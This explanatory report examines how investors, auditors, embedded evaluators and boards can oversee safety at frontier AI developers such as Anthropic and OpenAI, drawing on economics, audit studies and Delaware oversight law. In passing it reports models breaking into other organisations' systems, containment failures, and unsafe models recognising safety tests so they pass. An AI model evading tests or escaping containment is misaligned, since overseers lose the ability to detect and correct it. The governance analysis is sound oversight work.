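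Careful developers have a reason to volunteer more information. Suppose four developers spent four, three, two and one weeks checking their graders, and investors would value each company $1 billion higher for every week. If all four keep quiet, investors assume each spent the average of two and a half weeks, so the two most careful developers gain by showing their records. Investors then assume the two silent developers averaged a week and a half, so the one that spent two weeks gains by showing its records too. Investors can then infer that the only developer still silent spent one week.

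Economists call this unravelling. It works only if somebody can verify the records and companies have no innocent reason to stay silent. AI developers do have one, because describing how they train and grade a model could help their competitors. A developer that says nothing may therefore be protecting a trade secret or hiding cursory work.

### Twelve safety frameworks, graded

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer describes how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks, and sometimes when it would pause. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the passages that supported it and their reasons.

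Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use at other companies.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
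| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks barely exist yet. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, which is too weak a commitment for an outsider to show that a company has broken it.

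Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do. A company that scored 8% might check its graders for longer than one that scored 34%. The scores also depend on judgement and date from 2025. They are most useful as a measure of how easily outsiders could hold a company to its word. A promise to review every grader for at least two weeks before a large run, and to report all exceptions, would score well because an examiner could test whether the company had kept it.

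### What makes an audit informative

Investors learn something from a clean report only if a careless company would have trouble getting one. Examiners therefore need access to the records that would reveal carelessness, and enough competence to recognise it. They also need independence, because an examiner who depends on the company's goodwill may keep quiet about what he finds. They need a standard to judge against, or the company can always reply that their findings are not really a failure. Finally, they must be free to publish, since investors learn nothing from a report that the company can withhold.

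| | Financial audit of a listed US company | Safety evaluation of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | an auditor who doesn't get enough can refuse to approve the accounts | whatever the developer agrees to |
| Competence | a licensed profession | a small number of specialist researchers |
| Independence | the client pays, but auditors may not own its shares | evaluators mostly set their own rules |
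| Standard | detailed accounting rules | none that the field has settled on |
| Publication | the opinion appears with the accounts | depends on the contract |

If a company reports $10 billion in cash, accounting rules define what counts as cash, and the auditor can ask the bank whether the money is there. An auditor has no equivalent third party to ask whether a model is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who knows evaluators' work well from working at METR, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Developers don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

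Financial audits can fail even when the standard is good. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years while earning about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, suggests a partial way around the missing standard. Developers would make specific safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them. Evaluators could use calendars, code histories and interviews to check a claim like "Staff reviewed every grader for at least two weeks before the run", whereas "This model is safe" is too vague to check. Such an audit helps with hidden action but much less with symmetric uncertainty.

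Checking for hidden action can also take fairly little work. Suppose a run uses 2,000 graders and staff skipped reviewing 5% of them. An evaluator who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the unreviewed graders. If staff skipped only one, the sample would have a 3% chance of including it. A small team can therefore detect widespread carelessness but will usually miss a single bad decision, and one bad grader might be enough to cause trouble.

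### Who chooses and pays the examiner

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it for two years.

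In the new arrangement, the regulator's side assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, in which plants paid for their own audits, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. By a rough calculation, 93 of every 100 plants got a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report, which lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

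Auditors in the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded to the more accurate audits by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat checks and bonuses that encouraged accuracy. Its results are also an optimistic guide to what similar audits could achieve in AI. Pollution has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, and a second inspector can repeat the reading. The regulator could also punish a plant that failed. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, whereas very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and their staff tend to know the people they evaluate. Factual claims about what staff did are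 the part of AI safety most like a pollution reading, and a second evaluator could recheck some of them.

No central pool pays for evaluations of AI developers. The evaluator METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though the company gives it free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, that the tokens are worth money, and that some of METR's funding traces back to a charity whose main donors invested in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

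These are real weaknesses, and an accountant with the same ties would have trouble qualifying as independent. But METR does not seem to have held back criticism to avoid offending Anthropic. It publicly rejected the reasoning in the company's February report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Neither finding forced Anthropic to delay a model, so nobody knows whether the relationship would survive one that did.

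Competition among examiners could make the problem worse, because if developers can choose their certifier, the most lenient one may get the most business. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers, who would receive some protection from lawsuits in return for taking part. The proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete, and the Gujarat results suggest these would have to be strong.

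### What the pledges of September 2026 have produced

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and called on other developers to do the same. Evaluators with such access are called embedded evaluators. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues record looser support from Elon Musk, who wrote "Dario is right", and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who liked the direction but thought the details needed work.

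The argument for placing evaluators inside the company is that the most serious problems may begin long before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), also by Apollo Research, points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The risk also depends partly on factors outside the model, such as which of the model's activities the company monitors.

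Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This is a considerable change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic block it altogether, although the company removed nothing.

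METR soon used the new access to produce a report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

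METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers got the conclusion without most of its support. The remaining evidence was mostly an analysis of benchmark scores, and its result depends on which models are included. Anthropic's own index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, but outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions in exchange for getting the report, but suggests that Congress should ask to see the full version.

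An ordinary shareholder is unlikely to learn more about the redactions than a House of Commons committee did when it asked Anthropic about them in November. White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the full report or the omitted information, which was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

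METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and describe what they covered. This matters for unravelling because readers can be more suspicious about a question when they know the company withheld evidence on it. Readers of an ordinary company report don't know what is missing.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but finds the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Each evaluator gets the access its assessment needs, and METR's first assessment of alignment covers a single reinforcement learning run, the company's largest. METR had also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in October and found gaps.

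| Evaluation | What the evaluators could see | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | the model for 10 business days, benchmark scores, one interview | could edit the summary |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | the internal risk report | could redact or veto, but did neither |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November | internal data and about fifteen interviews | could redact confidential facts, and redacted many |
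| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's work comes closest to addressing the grader question. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, so the team will have to look at what the training rewarded. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can disclose the refusal, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to stay silent.

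On 3 December, the White House announced a 31 December deadline for AI companies to hire outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to meet it. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should test. Existing arrangements may also count, since Anthropic describes the underlying pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators" and OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of meeting it.

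An audit of controls could still be very useful. If the standards required a named person to approve the grader review before each large run, an auditor could check whether that had happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Investors who read a bad report have much the same problem. They can sell or refuse to provide more money, but they can't outvote the people in control.

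### Can share prices do the watching?

If enough investors sell, the price falls, which hurts managers who own shares or need to raise money. A share price can also combine what many people know, so no single investor has to understand everything. Something like this happened on the day the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by nearly 12%, while those of the other three main contractors fell by far less (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003, *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market*). An official commission took more than four months to report that a seal in the booster had failed.

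Traders quickly identified Morton Thiokol as the company responsible for the Challenger disaster, but only after seven people had died. The company's engineers had argued against the launch the night before, yet nothing in its share price had indicated the danger. Traders are good at reacting to an accident that everyone can see, but they can't react to a rushed grader check at an AI company because they don't see it.

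Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after people noticed a mistake about a telescope in an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard. Anyone could look up the right answer, and investors were reacting more to the suggestion that Google was falling behind its competitors than to any danger.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how share prices respond to AI safety incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when their models broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December. Researchers could instead study the share prices of the companies' backers, but the effects would be hard to detect. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion, and an incident lowers the developer's value by 5%. The backer loses $10 billion, or a third of 1% of its value.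 Its shares could easily move that much in a day for unrelated reasons.

Rosenbacke and colleagues may be right that investors "have priced speed, not risk", but a high share price doesn't prove it. Even perfectly informed traders would give a rare catastrophe little weight. In the earlier example, they would raise the company's value by $4 billion when it skipped the $5 billion delay, which would reward managers for putting everyone else at risk.

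Prices could do more about ordinary incidents, which drive away a developer's customers and are common enough for investors to learn from, but somebody has to investigate first. Suppose a fund bets against 10 million Anthropic shares and then proves that skipped grader checks have raised the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point. At the offer price of $83, that would justify a fall of about 8 cents a share, and the fund would make $830,000 on a bet of $830 million. It might make far more if the news frightened customers, but it would have to get the evidence without access to the company. Employees and embedded evaluators could investigate at much lower cost, but insider-trading law generally forbids them to trade on what they learn.

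## Can a board oversee technical choices that it cannot judge?

A board that does not understand neural networks can still refuse to approve a release until it sees evidence of safety, choose executives who share its aims, and make sure that bad news reaches it. But it will rarely know enough to overrule the staff on a technical question, so in practice the staff will make most decisions that affect safety.

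Directors have a large advantage over investors, who have to guess how careful a company is from its filings and share price. Directors can demand records, question employees and dismiss the chief executive, but they usually lack time and technical knowledge. A director who reads that staff spent two weeks checking the graders before a training run may have no idea whether two weeks was enough.

### Formal and real authority

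*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever has the information. A board that knows much less than management will usually approve what management proposes, because anything it picked for itself might be worse.

In their model, a principal and an agent choose one project from several that look alike at first, some of them very bad. Take the board as the principal and management as the agent. Each tries to find out which project is which, and either learns everything or learns nothing. An informed board picks its favourite. An uninformed board accepts management's recommendation, if management has one. Leaving out what the board spends on informing itself, its expected benefit is:

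E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

- B is the value to the board of the project it likes best.
- E is the probability that the board becomes informed.
- e is the probability that management becomes informed.
- α is the share of B that the board can expect from management's favourite project. It equals 1 if they want the same thing.

Suppose B is $10 billion, E is 0.1, e is 0.8 and α is 0.6.

| What happens | Probability | Value to the board | Contribution |
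|---|---|---|---|
| The board is informed and picks its favourite | 0.10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Only management is informed, and the board approves its proposal | 0.72 | $6 billion | $4.32 billion |
| Nobody is informed, and nothing goes ahead | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The total is $5.32 billion, or 0.532B, and about four fifths of it comes from accepting management's proposals. Rubber-stamping is less of a failure than it sounds, because a board that rejected every proposal it couldn't judge would get only $1 billion.

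If this board doubled its chance of being informed, from 0.1 to 0.2, its expected benefit would rise to $5.84 billion. If it instead chose managers whose aims were slightly closer to its own, raising α from 0.6 to 0.7, the benefit would rise to $6.04 billion. A board can therefore gain more by choosing people who share its aims than by becoming better informed itself. This is an argument for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which mostly chooses directors and leaves them to supervise the people who build models. But a board that can't judge a manager's decisions will also have trouble telling how closely his aims match its own.

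### Making managers prove their case

An uninformed board should approve management's favourite project only if α is positive, meaning that the project is likely to benefit the board. Releasing a dangerous model might harm the board. If α were −0.5, a board that approved whatever management proposed would expect to lose $2.6 billion. It would do better to reject every proposal it didn't understand and keep its $1 billion.

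In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a better option than either blind approval or blanket refusal. Suppose one project would harm the board, and management can prove which one. The board can announce that it will approve nothing until management has ruled that project out. Management wants its own plan to go ahead, so it supplies the proof, and the board avoids the harmful project without having to identify it by itself.

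OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risk, like those that operators prepare in aviation and nuclear power. The staff who know the most about the run would then have to justify it to the board members who know the least about it.

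The footnote assumes what economists call hard information, which the other side can verify easily. The number of graders that staff reviewed fits that definition, but a claim that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive does not. If management is as uncertain as the board, it can't prove that claim even to itself. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. A board that insisted on the aviation standard today would probably approve nothing, so boards have to make a technical judgement about how much less to accept.

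### What managers choose to tell the board

Giving a board the final say can make managers less open with it. A manager who explains what he knows makes it easier for the board to investigate, and an informed board may choose something he likes less.

In the model, β is the share of his own benefit that the manager would keep if the board's favourite project went ahead, and e is his chance of being informed. He volunteers information only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8 and β is 0.6, he says nothing, because he will probably find out what he needs to know, and a board that has learned nothing will then accept his plan. He has more reason to stay silent as his chance of being informed rises. If the board could not overrule him, he would lose nothing by telling it everything he knew.

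Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with too many decisions to supervise, or too little time for each, loses real authority even though its formal powers stay the same. They mention directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and then usually have to approve it. A safety committee that first hears about a model a week before its launch is in much the same position.

Staff under close supervision make less effort to find good projects, because they expect the board to overrule them. But this applies to decisions where nobody knows the right answer in advance. More checking improves behaviour when everyone already knows what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. Skipping a required safety test is more like embezzlement than like a failed research idea, so directors can strictly enforce the company's rules while leaving the choice of training data to people who understand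 it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The first version of OpenAI's committee was weak. OpenAI (2024) asked it to make recommendations to the full board, and one of its four members was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was reviewing. Altman was no longer a member by September of that year, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, the director of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company addressed the safety concerns.

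When the company restructured in October 2025, the committee remained part of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. According to the news agency UNB, he has "full observation rights", which include access to the company's board meetings and to all safety-related information.

In another concession to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that when the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, regards this concession as the most important. In the earlier example of a delay that costs investors $5 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $5 billion, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation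 would have to weigh it. OpenAI's directors could still argue that falling behind a careless competitor would harm the mission. The company hasn't publicly explained which decisions it classes as safety and security, so outsiders don't know how widely the rule applies.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage their users' mental health (Fortune, 2025). A remit this broad is likely to overload the committee, in Aghion and Tirole's sense of the term.

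The committee depends heavily on management for what it sees. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that studies test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision and may act without the group taking part. The board's committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

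Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation. Managers go ahead without asking, and the principal steps in only if the harm it would prevent is greater than the cost of stopping. If withdrawing a model that customers already use would cost $2 billion, a board that counted only the company's money would tolerate a problem that would cost $1 billion, even though the board would have fixed the same problem if it had been found before the launch. This is why the committee's power to hold up a release is valuable, although the framework, which was written before the restructuring, doesn't mention it.

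The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Those requests closely resemble the strategy in Aghion and Tirole's footnote. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it, and that the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. By that standard, the committee has some real authority over releases. But the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened, so the reasons may have been anything from serious dangers to missing paperwork.

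The committee's authority over earlier decisions is much less certain. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the company's earlier containment failures before the break-in at Hugging Face. If it did not, its right to stop a release would not have helped, because the models involved were still in testing.

The committee's members are part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, although it has hired people to make grants. If five members each spent one day a week on committee work, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee. METR's team for its report on research speed at Anthropic was more than twice that size.

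The committee therefore needs to know who produces the evidence it reads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company is also revising its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A director without training in machine learning can still ask whether the company is using that extra computing for monitoring six months later.

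The old framework also contained a rule that any director could have checked. If a model reached the "Critical" level of ability in a field such as cybersecurity, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity and restarted its largest training run in August 2026 without publishing the update. The company did pause some work and add protections. Even a director who could not judge those protections could have asked to see the written standard.

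### Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the committee gained a second AI researcher, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director and a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet a condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board.

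Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it responded well to the challenge. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but he presents these figures as rough statements of belief, not the output of a model. He also asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results that they can verify, and it is sensible to judge his own committee the same way.

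An expert can raise E, the chance that the board understands what it is deciding. Experts may do more good by knowing which evidence to ask for, because a reassuring summary from managers is less likely to satisfy them. But even experts can't ask about an incident that nobody has mentioned to them.

Employees can fill that gap if they feel free to speak. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote directly to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that safety staff see risks before anyone else and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the company's norms. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but it illustrates a weakness in having leaders brief the committee, since in cases like this they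 would be describing a dispute they had taken part in.

### Anthropic's approval rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge most risk assessments. Sharma explains that under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, they also decide whether the resulting plan to develop or release a model can go ahead. Before each release, the company's internal Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee model safety and security.

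The exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on the dangers of other developers' AI. An extra check makes sense there, because any company with a careless competitor can cite those dangers. OpenAI's framework allows the same reasoning. The company may relax a safeguard after a competitor releases a dangerous system without one, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor.

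Two approvals are safer than one only if the second body might notice something the first missed. If the board and the Trust each had an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw in the report, the chance that at least one would find it would be 19%. If both relied on the same summary by the same staff, the chance might stay close to 10%. If the two executives also decided whether a report depends "heavily" on the argument, they would control when anyone else checked them. Sharma advises investors to ask who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals it needs.

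The Trust, which has no part in daily management, is further from the technical work than the board. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company wanted the trustees to make sure that its leaders had good reason to evaluate models carefully, and it gave them a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the business. (Christiano was one of the five original trustees.)

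| Body | What it can do | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | recommend safeguards and further tests | the company's test results and safety reports |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | require reports, delay or stop a release | briefings from company leaders and contact with safety staff |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | decide whether risk assessments and plans are adequate | company staff |
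| Anthropic's board safety and risk committee | help oversee model safety and security | presumably management and staff |
| Anthropic's board and Trust together | approve or reject certain risk reports | the report, which the company writes |

Every body in the table depends mainly on information that the company's own people prepare. Sharma's account of Anthropic's committee doesn't mention the committee having its own staff, either. Embedded evaluators could help. METR or Apollo Research could report directly to a committee before management edited their findings, and the committee could send them back with questions. Directors already have a right to see the trade secrets that companies redact from public reports.

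### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors to make some effort to find out what is happening in their company. This duty is named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Caremark, a healthcare company, had pleaded guilty to a federal charge over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for getting important information to them. Only a sustained or systematic failure would breach the duty, and he thought such a claim might be the hardest in corporate law to win.

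In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can do so by failing completely to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its reports.

For years, hardly any shareholder claims that directors had failed to oversee their company survived a motion to dismiss. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. It concerned Blue Bell, which made only ice cream and whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it, and did not require managers to report contamination. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes gave no sign that directors were told. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly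 discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough when food safety was "mission critical", and allowed the case to continue.

The Boeing decision of 2021 is a closer parallel with AI because the danger lay partly in software. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. According to the complaint, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, the full board didn't discuss it regularly, and there was no established way for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors. Management's reports focused on production and money. The court let the main claim against the directors proceed, and they settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither *Marchand* nor the Boeing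 case reached trial, so the courts were assuming that the shareholders' allegations were true.

The Boeing court asked whether a reporting system existed, not whether the directors should have understood the software or demanded a second sensor. The first question is much easier for a judge, who can answer it by reading committee charters, agendas and minutes. Judges are poorly placed to review engineering, and after a crash almost any design decision looks foolish. If directors were liable for every technical mistake, sensible people would refuse the job or approve nothing that carried a risk. To be liable, directors must also have acted in bad faith, and directors who honestly approve a bad design after a proper briefing have not acted in bad faith.

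Take two AI developers whose models cause the same disaster. The first company's directors read monthly safety reports, asked questions and approved the release after hearing that staff considered the risk low. The second company's directors never discussed safety. Only the second group is likely to face a serious claim, even if the first group approved the worse model. A governance expert in Musk's lawsuit applied similar reasoning to OpenAI. The news site Piedmont Exedra reports his opinion that a board can't accept a chief executive's skipping a safety review, even if things turn out well. (He was answering on the basis of facts that Musk's lawyer alleged.)

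The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to raise E above zero and little reason to go much further. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so a complaint like the one against Boeing would be hard to bring against them. Shareholders would have to show that directors ignored warnings that reached them, so a manager who withheld warnings would have protected the board from liability.

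Directors' duty of oversight is also strongest where a company breaks the law. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages, because it regarded this as a failure to judge business risk rather than a failure to prevent wrongdoing. Directors of an AI developer that had broken no law could offer the same defence. New laws may weaken that defence. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it does not follow the governance framework it published in May 2026. Ignoring that framework would look more like the lawbreaking that courts expect directors to prevent.

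### What happened at banks

Bank directors also oversee risks that few of them could assess alone, and the 2008 financial crisis tested that oversight. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies and built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and one of the five best-paid people there, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of the committee's independent members had banking experience.

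Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and lend carefully, in which case the officer isn't the reason for the lower risk. The study compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences in caution, but a bank that became more cautious could still skew the result. The result is still encouraging for AI companies because it concerns the officer's standing, not the directors' technical skill. Investors could ask the same questions of a developer, such as whether the Responsible Scaling Officer is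 among its best-paid executives and how often the safety committee meets.

The evidence on expert directors is mixed. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of 592 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Banks whose boards had less financial experience lost more in the crisis, and inexperience was especially common at state-owned banks.

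In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. Those banks did slightly better in good times but much worse during the crisis. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts. They think the directors supported the risks because the risks looked good for shareholders at the time.

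The two findings are compatible if expertise makes a board better at getting what it wants. The American experts worked for shareholders, who gain from risk in good years and share the cost of a collapse with everyone else. An AI expert on a board that answers to investors might likewise see that a release is dangerous for the public but worth the risk for the company. Kolter and Christiano sit on the board of a nonprofit with a duty to its mission. This matters because the same two researchers might approve more releases on a committee with a duty to maximise the share price.

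### Sharma's test

Sharma proposes a practical three-part test for boards: the authority to pause, the money to sustain a pause, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules.

For the first, the company should write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work restarts and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't release first and explain later. For the second, the finance chief should work out how the 90-day delay discussed earlier would affect cash, pay and promises to customers, and which bills would still fall due (roughly $17 billion at Anthropic). For the third, staff should promptly report any bypass to the responsible committee, which should require a plan to correct it and impose penalties for an unauthorised override.

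Outsiders could check most of this without understanding how a model works, and a board that failed these checks would have little real authority in a crisis. But at Meta or SpaceX, the person the board might need to punish controls enough votes to replace the board.

Writing down what evidence triggers a pause is the hardest part, and a good procedure can't make up for missing science. On the better of the two safety tests in the earlier example, 60 unsafe models and 45 safe ones fail out of every 1,000. If each failure led to a pause costing $17 billion, the board would spend about $30 billion for every unsafe model it caught. When unsafe models recognise the test, only 10 of them fail, along with the same 45 safe ones, and the cost per unsafe model caught rises to about $94 billion. Even a board with full authority and plenty of cash might reasonably stop pausing at that cost, which would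 let nearly all the unsafe models through.

The penalties also have a gap, because they apply only when someone knowingly breaks a rule and someone else notices. An engineer who rushes through a grader check in an afternoon hasn't overridden a pause if nobody called one. Unless the company sets a minimum time for the check and records how long it took, the committee has no violation to punish and will probably never hear that the check was rushed.

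## Can executives be paid to be careful?

Pay can deter carelessness that somebody is likely to discover. It does little to prevent rare disasters, and a large bonus for revenue or speed can make an AI company more dangerous. At several leading developers, the people in control own so many shares that an ordinary bonus would hardly affect them.

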